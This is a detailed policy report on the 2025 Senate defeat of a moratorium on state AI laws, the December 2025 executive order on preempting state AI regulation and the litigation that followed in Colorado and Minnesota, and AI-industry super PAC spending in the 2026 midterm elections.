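State officials of both parties were the core of the opposition. Forty state attorneys general called the House proposal "irresponsible" and "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* (2025). More than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, signed a separate letter opposing the proposal. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked Congress to drop the provision. Sanders had been Trump's press secretary, so it was hard to dismiss the governors as opponents of the president.

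These officials had their own laws to protect. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, Cruz's home state, had just signed a broad AI law, and Republican state senator Angela Paxton called the moratorium "federal overreach", according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, discussed the moratorium's dangers with Blackburn and Cantwell at a public event on 18 June. *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) includes a statement from Skrmetti praising Blackburn after the vote.

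Child-safety advocates, musicians and writers also opposed the moratorium. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that it would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, also rejected the compromise and complained that the two senators had not consulted it. *Senator Cruz Joins the States on AI Safe Harbor Collapse*, a post on the artists' rights blog The Trichordist, called the moratorium a "toxic AI safe harbor", and the Writers Guild of America East told its members to phone their senators.

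The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank close to the Trump movement, and the liberal Center for American Progress both opposed the moratorium. Many conservatives distrusted large technology companies because they believed social media firms had suppressed conservative speech. Others cared mainly about states' rights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, broke with the rest of the industry in a *New York Times* op-ed. He sympathised with the wish for simpler rules but called a moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" when there was no federal plan to replace state laws.

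### Who lobbied for it

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, which both supported it through the trade association INCOMPAS. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars, told Punchbowl News that it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements. Another group, the American Innovators Network, contacted Senate offices and used targeted emails, calls and texts. TechNet, an association whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, also supported a pause, although Anthropic's chief executive opposed one.

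OpenAI's leaders publicly supported preemption. Sam Altman told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules, and Chris Lehane endorsed preemption on LinkedIn shortly before the vote. Inside the administration, Lutnick and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed the moratorium.

It is less clear who started the effort. A technology lobbyist who opposed the moratorium told Obsolete that it came from Andreessen Horowitz, not the largest companies, which all wanted it but feared looking greedy. A consultant to opposition groups told Obsolete that it began as a coordinated effort by technology companies facing state bills, and that it had gone further than those companies imagined. Both sources were anonymous and on the opposing side. Their accounts do not quite agree, but both fit the public record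 in that the largest companies mostly worked through associations.

The consultant also thought the companies had damaged their position with Democrats. Senior California Democrats in Congress had helped defeat SB 1047. Once preemption became part of a Republican budget bill, it was harder for national Democrats to join the industry against a state bill such as New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had just passed.

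### How the deal collapsed in a day

On the morning of Monday 30 June, the Senate began a "vote-a-rama", a session in which senators may offer and vote on as many amendments as they like. Nguyen reconstructed the day in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a report for The Verge. At about 8am Mike Davis, a conservative activist and lawyer, phoned Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts the podcast *War Room*. Davis called the compromise worse than the original and asked for an hour of airtime. He and Bannon spent the day urging listeners to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty". Davis later said 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts.

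Bannon also spoke to Blackburn and promised her his audience's support. At about 6pm he announced on air that she had abandoned the deal, which had lasted roughly a day. She confirmed this two hours later, saying in a statement that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". By about 9pm she and Cantwell had filed an amendment to remove the whole section.

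Bannon and Davis took the credit, and Republican staff and lobbyists who followed the vote agreed, as did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that opposed the moratorium. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. More than a hundred organisations had spent the day explaining why the exemptions might not protect the laws she cared about, which gave her other reasons to change her mind. On the Senate floor she said only that there were "problems with the language". The phone campaign probably mattered more for other Republicans, who were less interested in the details and had more reason to fear Trump's voters.

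Trump could have changed the outcome. Cruz told the Senate that the president had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement." Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reported that Trump never said anything specific about the moratorium in public. According to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Davis said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. Lobbyists expected a presidential statement at 1am that would give Republicans political cover to vote for the moratorium, but none came.

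Shortly after 4am on 1 July, Cruz withdrew the compromise. He blamed outside interests, naming China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups", but not the Republican governors and attorneys general. He then proposed that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, and 99 senators, including Cruz, voted to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. He had just announced his retirement and was later one of three Republicans to vote against the budget bill.

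### What 99–1 measures

The 99–1 vote does not show how many senators wanted a moratorium, because it took place after the compromise had failed. By then, voting to keep the moratorium would have angered governors, parents' groups and Bannon's listeners without saving it. Cruz offered a voice vote because he recognised that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter".

News reports from the preceding days allow a rough count of how senators were really divided. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus eventually voted to remove the provision, and the table is based on the assumption that they would have done so on any of those days. Opponents needed 51 votes because Vance could have broken a tie against them.

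| Time | Republicans known to be opposed | Total against | Most possible in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, before the compromise | Blackburn, Hawley, Johnson, Paul | 51 | 49 |
| Morning of 30 June, with the compromise | Hawley, Paul | 49 | 51 |
| Evening of 30 June, after Blackburn left | Blackburn, Hawley, Paul | 50 | 50 |
| Later that night | Blackburn, Collins, Hawley, Murkowski, Paul | 52 | 48 |
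| Recorded vote, 1 July | All except Tillis | 99 | 1 |

The first row, from The Texas Tribune, shows that the ten-year version was probably already lost, which explains why Cruz needed Blackburn. The next two rows are from Nguyen, who reported that supporters seemed to have enough votes on Monday morning even without Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, and that losing Blackburn left the Senate split 50–50. Susan Collins of Maine then co-sponsored the amendment to remove the provision, and the Congressional Record also lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a co-sponsor.

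If Blackburn had kept to the deal, between 48 and 51 senators would probably have voted for it. The higher figure assumes that every Republican except Hawley and Paul would have accepted the compromise. The lower one assumes that Collins, Murkowski and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, an early critic, would also have opposed it. Nobody reported how these three viewed the compromise. Cornyn, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had also expressed concerns about earlier versions, so even 48 may be slightly too high. Cruz said that the deal "would have passed easily", but the reporting suggests that it would have passed or failed by one or two votes.

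Even if the Senate had kept the moratorium, the House would still have had to approve the Senate's changes to the bill. The House passed the final bill, without the moratorium, by 218 to 214 on 3 July, according to Inside Privacy. If two of the 218 had switched sides over the moratorium, the tie would have defeated the bill. Greene had promised to vote no, and other members of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, had also criticised the provision. But Trump and the party's leaders would have pressed them hard to give way.

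The 99–1 vote exaggerates the industry's isolation, since nearly half the Senate had probably been willing to support some version of its proposal the night before. But that support was shallow, and Cruz could not keep a majority even after cutting a national ten-year ban down to a five-year condition that states could refuse, all within a month. When the compromise failed, only one senator would go on record supporting it.

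The vote is also weak evidence of opposition to preemption in general. Blackburn objected to blocking states "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, which implies she would accept preemption if it came with federal rules. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who opposed the moratorium, told StateScoop that a good federal standard might have justified overriding some state laws. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said "we're still gonna work it", and that autumn House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill.

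## The December 2025 executive order and the attempts to enforce it

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill. Congress had still not agreed to override state AI laws, so the order relied on powers the executive branch already had. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It also directed two federal regulators to look for ways to preempt state laws under statutes written long before modern AI.

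The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), repeats two arguments that companies and investors had used against SB 1047: that a patchwork of state rules is hard on start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. It also claims that states are making companies "embed ideological bias" in AI models, an argument that had played almost no part in the fight over SB 1047. The only state law it describes is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which it suggests may force models to produce false results.

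David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has a role in nearly every task the order assigns. The Attorney General must consult him on which state laws to challenge, the Commerce Department on which are onerous, and both regulators on their proceedings. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who was to draft a preemption bill with him, had both backed the 2025 moratorium. OpenAI, Meta and Google had pressed the White House to try again after the moratorium failed, but that does not show that they wrote any part of the order.

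Most of the deadlines fell on 11 March 2026, 90 days after the signing.

| Body | Task | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Joined a suit against Colorado and supported one against Minnesota |
| Commerce Department | Publish a review naming onerous state laws | 11 March 2026 | No clear public record of a list |
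| Commerce Department | Set conditions on leftover BEAD money | 11 March 2026 | No confirmed case of a state losing money |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start considering a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when consumer law preempts state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposal on 1 July, apparently not yet final |

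### The list of onerous laws

Much of the order depends on the Commerce Department's list. States lose access to broadband money only if the list names one of their laws, and the FCC does not have to act until the department publishes the list. The task force, however, can sue over any state law it considers unlawful.

The list would have no legal force of its own. The order does not define "onerous", but it requires the department to name, at a minimum, laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that make companies disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. One objection is that only a court can decide whether a disclosure law is unconstitutional. Six days before the list was due, a federal judge refused a request from Elon Musk's company xAI to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The judge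 found that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" did not show that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (24 April 2026) noted that the Commerce Department had been due to publish its review by 11 March. There is no clear public record that it has done so since. This is conjecture, but the department may have let the deadline pass without giving the Justice Department a list of state laws to challenge because an even-handed list might have embarrassed the White House. Texas also has a broad AI law, and most states under full Republican control passed AI legislation in 2026.

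### The condition on broadband money

Like Senator Cruz's moratorium, the order used BEAD, the federal broadband programme, to pressure states. It threatened only "non-deployment funds", the part of a state's share left after it has paid to build networks. The administration had increased this remainder through rule changes it called the "Benefit of the Bargain" reforms.

The legal theory is that the federal government may set terms for its own grants. The Supreme Court has said that Congress must state such terms clearly and they must relate to the programme's purpose. The order directs the department to describe how differing state AI laws threaten BEAD networks, presumably to establish that link. But it is hard to see how a California rule on safety plans for frontier models affects whether a rural household gets fast internet.

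A larger difficulty is that Congress never attached this condition to BEAD, which it created to expand internet access. The Senate voted to remove Cruz's provision tying the programme to AI laws, and states could cite that vote in court. The order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which may be very little.

*All states and territories secure approvals from NTIA on BEAD final proposals* (Quinlan, 2026) reported that by 26 August 2026 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, had approved the final plans of every state and territory, including California and New York. Illinois came last, seven weeks after its governor signed SB 315, which requires audits of frontier developers. The AI law evidently did not prevent the approval, and nothing shows that it caused the delay. However, the approvals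 provide little evidence about the order's threat, because the plans mainly concern building networks.

In September, NTIA told states not to expect more guidance soon on how they could use the rest of the money, known as non-deployment funds (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). In November, it sent them lists of places that might qualify for another round of BEAD funding, and state broadband offices had about three months to handle challenges to those lists (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*). Without a list from Commerce, NTIA had no official basis for excluding any state over its AI laws.

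The order also directed every federal agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants, which an agency may award as it chooses. A state that already had a law that conflicted with the conditions could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. This arrangement would work much like the 2025 moratorium.

### The FCC and disclosure rules

The order's instruction to the FCC matters most for state laws on frontier AI. It directs the agency to consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties, so a weak federal standard that preempted those duties would remove most of what the two laws require.

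The FCC would need authority from Congress to issue such a rule, and it regulates communications, such as telephone service, broadcasting and satellites. Using the internet does not make an AI developer a telephone company, and no statute clearly gives the FCC authority over AI developers. A court would probably require clearer authority before letting the commission displace state laws on a subject this important.

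If the Commerce Department had met its deadline, the FCC would have had to open a proceeding by 9 June, but only to decide whether to adopt a standard. The FCC provision, which threatened SB 53 more than any other part of the order, was therefore the furthest from taking effect.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. The order directed the agency to explain when that prohibition preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, which it released on 1 July, 16 weeks late. Moriarty (2026) observed that the release came hours before a holiday weekend. The FTC accepted comments until the end of July.

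The FTC reasons that people who use an AI system reasonably expect it to try to be accurate and to do what they asked. If a company secretly steers the system towards an ideological goal, it deceives them, which violates Section 5. A state law that requires such steering would require deception, so the FTC considers it "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." On this view, a company could not defend itself by saying that it was following state law.

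The proposal's own text weakens the last step. A company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by truthfully telling customers what its model aims to do, according to the version in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). If so, a company can obey both laws by reducing bias as the state requires and disclosing that it has done so. The two standards would not conflict the way the Supreme Court's avocado rules do. The FTC would have to show either that disclosure could not work in practice or that the state law obstructs some broader purpose of the FTC Act.

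The theory also assumes that correcting for bias makes a system less accurate. Suppose a bank trains a lending model on its past decisions, and its staff used to reject reliable borrowers from certain neighbourhoods. Correcting the bias would make the model match those decisions less closely but predict repayment more accurately. In other cases a correction might reduce accuracy, so the effect depends on the model and what it is supposed to predict. The National Consumer Law Center, whose lawyers work on behalf of low-income consumers, accused the FTC in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* of treating every attempt to address discrimination as a source of inaccuracy.

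The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected in a joint comment published by EFF (2026) that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws "that Congress has not displaced". They also argued that the proposal violates the First Amendment, because it would make a federal agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that its vague wording would help officials put improper pressure on developers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other civil rights organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the statement.

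The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes state regulation of AI, was more sympathetic. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in *Public Comment re*, agreed that some state laws threaten free speech but questioned whether federal regulators should decide what makes a model accurate. The criticism is awkward for the administration, which in its order accuses states of violating the First Amendment. It is unclear why the FTC may tell a company what its model should say about race or sex if a state may not.

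Even a final statement would have limited force, because a policy statement announces how an agency intends to apply the law, and a court deciding whether Section 5 preempts a state law would reach its own conclusion. A company could still cite the statement in its defence, and the FTC could use it to threaten companies that follow state law. No court had ruled on the theory by early December.

### Colorado's AI Act

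Colorado was the order's example, the Justice Department's first target and the FTC's main illustration. Its legislature passed SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it reluctantly and worried that it might drive technology companies away, according to Fox News. The Act covered "high-risk" AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job. It had little to do with the catastrophic risks that SB 1047 addressed.

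Colorado's AI Act would have required both the companies that built the AI systems it covered and those that used them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An employer that used AI to screen applicants would have needed a risk management programme, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures, according to the law firm Proskauer, which called the Act the most comprehensive AI law in the country. Unlike SB 53, it applied to ordinary businesses that had never trained a model, so business opposition was broad. Colorado postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 after legislators failed to agree on a revision, and the Act had not yet taken effect when President Trump attacked it in his order.

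xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The company argued that the Act would make it abandon the search for objective truth and promote the state's views on racial justice.

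The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. AI Law Wiki's *XAI Corp v Weiser* calls this move the task force's first concrete action. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government enter any equal protection case that the Attorney General certifies as important to the public. The judge let the department join on that ground the same day, and Colorado did not object.

The department based its argument on equal protection, not preemption. According to the Justice Department (2026), the Act pushed companies to treat people differently by race and sex, because they would have to adjust their systems whenever results differed between groups. The Act also exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination". Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's Civil Rights Division, said that Colorado was making companies "infect their products with woke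 DEI ideology".

The exemption was probably the more vulnerable part, since the Supreme Court has become very sceptical of racial preferences, but a court could have struck it down and left the rest of the Act in force. The broader argument would reach well beyond AI. Federal employment law has long prohibited some hiring practices that disadvantage one group without good reason, even if the employer did not intend it. If a law is unconstitutional because it makes companies watch for unequal results, much of that older law is in danger too.

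No judge has ruled on either argument. On the day the department joined, the parties asked the court to suspend the case, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. Colorado may not investigate or enforce the Act over any violation that occurs earlier than 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to make that request. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the agreement as protecting xAI and advises other companies to keep watching the case, although the court's order does not expressly limit the protection to xAI.

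On 14 May, Colorado replaced the Act with a lighter law, SB 26-189, which AI Law Wiki (2026) lists as a compromise bill. It was signed 35 days after xAI sued and 20 days after the Justice Department joined the suit. The litigation may have contributed to the change, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

The longer history makes that doubtful. Polis had wanted changes since 2024, businesses had lobbied for them, and legislators had already postponed the Act to allow time for a rewrite. The court's order of 27 April applied to "any legislation replacing or amending" the Act in that session, so both sides already expected a new law. The suits may still have influenced the new law's content or hurried legislators who might otherwise have delayed again. They also gave Colorado a reason to accept the pause, since the state had little to gain from paying to defend a law it was about to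 repeal.

The weaker law did not satisfy the administration. In July the FTC's proposal named Colorado's "recently revised" Act as one that might lead companies to deceive consumers. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that the state had already repealed the original rules, but PPC Land read the proposal as an attack on the revised law as well. The suit also remains open. The docket showed no injunction request from xAI by mid-November, and the agreement not to enforce covers the revised law, so Colorado still cannot be sure when it may enforce it.

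### Minnesota's ban on nudification

Minnesota passed a law that was much easier to defend politically. On 7 May 2026, 13 days after the Justice Department joined the Colorado case, it enacted a ban on AI "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic nude images of identifiable people from ordinary photographs. Legislators had approved it by 197 votes to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The law applies to websites, apps and software that let users create such images, and carries penalties of up to $500,000 per violation.

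xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Its complaint rested only on the First Amendment, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records. The company accepted that Minnesota "likely has a compelling interest" in preventing nude deepfakes and said that its own rules already prohibited them. Its objection was that the law made a company liable whenever a user managed to create a forbidden image, even if the company had tried to prevent it. xAI said it would therefore have to limit its image tools in Minnesota, and that people making satire or restoring family photographs would lose them too, according to MPR News (2026).

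The Minnesota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, also thought parts of the law went too far (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*).

The Justice Department played a smaller role in Minnesota than in Colorado. On 18 August it filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views without becoming a party. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it did not ask for an injunction. A state law can be stricter than federal law without conflicting with it.

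The filing was also in tension with the order, which exempts "child safety protections" from the preemption bill it asks White House advisers to draft. Minnesota had defended its ban partly as a child safety measure. Legislators had heard about a study estimating that a one-click AI image-editing tool had produced about 3 million sexualised images in its first 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children. The order's exemption does not bind the task force, so the department broke no rule. But the filing made it harder for the White House to claim that it objected only to what the America First Policy Institute, an allied think tank, calls "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

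On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case proceeded. Courts grant such injunctions only if the challenger would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's enactment to sue, and Frank wrote that this delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". The state's brief, published by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, also argued that xAI alleged only financial losses, which courts do not normally treat as irreparable.

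Frank also found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State", because nobody disputed the damage these images do. He thought Minnesota could reasonably conclude that punishing users after the images had spread was not enough. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, or even whether xAI was likely to win.

xAI appealed the same day the state won, and four weeks later, on 2 October, the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while it considers the case, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts often treat even a short loss of free-speech rights as irreparable, so the appeals judges may have thought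 that Frank gave too much weight to the delay. Nothing in the order suggests that they accepted an argument about federal preemption, which xAI had not made.

### Law or hesitation

The order had achieved little legally by December 2026. The Colorado and Minnesota cases had produced no ruling that federal law preempts a state AI law, and neither xAI nor the Justice Department had pleaded preemption in its complaint. The department could not have been very confident in such a claim, because there was almost no federal AI law for a state to contradict, and the order's "minimally burdensome" policy did not fill that gap.

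The order could still work if legislators dropped or weakened bills to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of a grant. This would be hard to detect, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. Without a list from Commerce, no state can be sure that its laws are safe, which may even strengthen the deterrent. But the threat becomes less believable with each month that no state loses money.

States that went ahead often did so soon after a federal move against state AI laws.

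| State decision | Preceding federal step | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| New York signs the RAISE Act, 19 December 2025 | Trump signs the order | 8 |
| Minnesota enacts its nudification ban, 7 May 2026 | Justice Department joins the Colorado suit | 13 |
| Colorado weakens its AI Act, 14 May 2026 | Justice Department joins the Colorado suit | 20 |
| Illinois signs SB 315, 6 July 2026 | FTC releases its proposal | 5 |
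| California signs SB 813, 9 September 2026 | Justice Department supports xAI against Minnesota | 22 |

Only Colorado retreated, and it had been trying to change its law since before the order. Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act, but the industry had lobbied her for months before December. Illinois went further than California or New York by requiring audits.

These states are unrepresentative because all five have Democratic governors, who have little reason to please President Trump. Hesitation is more likely in Republican states, where the White House can also press legislators directly, as it did in Florida and Utah. But Republican states kept passing AI laws in 2026. Many of the year's new laws, such as those on companion chatbots, dealt with subjects close to child safety, so the order may have steered some legislators towards topics that the administration had promised to exempt.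 They may equally have chosen those topics because voters cared about them.

Lawsuits stopped enforcement in Colorado and Minnesota, but xAI started both, and it could have sued under the Constitution without the executive order. The Justice Department's support may have encouraged Colorado to agree to a pause. In Minnesota, the department's filing did not stop the law, which went on hold only when xAI appealed.

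## Election spending by the AI industry and its opponents

While the Trump administration tried to deter states with lawsuits and grant conditions, AI investors and executives raised money to influence the legislators who write AI laws. They mainly used super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. By September 2026, AI developers and a few of their executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and related non-profits, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

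OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz funded a political network that wants federal law to override state AI laws. Anthropic funded a rival network that wants stronger safeguards.

### How a super PAC influences legislators

A super PAC can affect who gets elected by buying advertisements for or against a candidate. Its spending tends to have the most effect in primaries, where turnout is low and voters can't choose by party.

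Election spending can also influence legislators in races where none of the money is spent. A legislator who sees a colleague face an $8 million campaign after writing an AI bill may decide not to write one. Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, started with about $100 million, enough for roughly twelve campaigns of that size. Because nobody knew which candidates it might target, many more than twelve had reason to be careful.

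The AI spending networks copied their method from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes it as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules and helping allies in both parties. In 2024 the crypto industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and took credit when he lost. Brian Armstrong of the crypto company Coinbase boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

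The threat depends on a reputation for winning, which a super PAC can improve by spending modest sums on candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted only 10 wins in the 18 competitive races. Brown returned to the Senate that November, although the crypto industry had spent $64 million to stop him.

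AI groups also backed favourites. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $700,000 supporting Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary that he led by 15 to 20 points, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026).

### The industry's committees

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its first donors were OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, according to *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. Conway had also fought SB 1047. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million and that the Brockmans gave $25 million.

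The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the industry's money as a way to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. One arm of the network, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent on the same side in several Senate races.

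According to Gage, federal filings up to 6 November 2026 show that Leading the Future and its allies spent $27.9 million supporting or opposing candidates. The network finished the election with a little over $20 million in the bank. That leaves about half of the original $100 million unexplained. Some of it may have been pledges that donors had not yet paid, or spending on advertising about AI that did not support or oppose a candidate.

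The network's payments are also hard to trace. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

Meta set up its own committees and concentrated on the states. The first, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, supports candidates in that state. The second, the American Technology Excellence Project, works against AI laws nationwide. The Tech Oversight Project reported in autumn 2025 that Meta had promised the committee "tens of millions" of dollars. Totals for congressional races leave out spending on races for governor and state legislature, so they understate the industry's effort in the states, where most AI laws are written.

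### The groups on the other side

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. It too has an arm for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million, and other Anthropic employees also contributed.

Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated non-profit, Public First Action. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported the first $20 million, which came early in 2026. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the donations on elections. This condition matters less than it may seem, because the non-profit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and ask other donors to pay for its campaigns.

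Two smaller groups were more hostile to the industry as a whole. Guardrails Alliance drew on AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together had leaders from Democratic politics. Both mainly tried to defeat candidates, and Guardrails said it wanted to make AI money "politically toxic".

According to Gage, these groups and Public First together spent $44.4 million, about 60% more than the industry's side. White, who counts more broadly, puts total AI spending at $79 million across 68 seats, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats. Much of that $50.2 million was spent on a single primary in Manhattan.

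### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's State Assembly who trained as a computer scientist, co-wrote the RAISE Act. He and Scott Wiener announced runs for the House of Representatives in the same week of October 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Bores wanted to succeed Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th district, which is so Democratic that the party's primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect choose its next member.

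Leading the Future made Bores its main target. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which was 42% of the two networks' primary spending.

Besides AI policy, Leading the Future's advertisements also criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software the federal immigration agency ICE uses. This was a damaging subject in a Democratic primary, and Bores answered that he had left the company over its work with ICE. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's first donors, had co-founded Palantir.

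Bores came second to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had wanted to keep Bores, who co-wrote a state AI law, out of Congress, and it succeeded. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain a member who opposed regulation.

It is also unclear whether the advertisements changed the result. Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and he faced several rivals. Zohran Mamdani, New York's mayor, stayed out of the race (Strauss, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*, 2026). All three candidates he endorsed in other contested House primaries won that day (NPR, *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, 2026). In those districts, at least, voters were choosing based on issues other than AI, such as Israel and how far left the party should move.

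The campaign was an ambiguous warning to other legislators, because it showed that the author of a state AI law could face an $8 million opposition campaign but might receive even more support from the other side. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Both networks became more cautious after June. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and automation. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future may also have avoided close races because a group that wants influence with both parties gains little by helping either one win control of Congress.

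### The results in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. In *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, Franzen (2026) reported that, by an early count, Democrats had gained at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans. Later counts put the House gain above 40.

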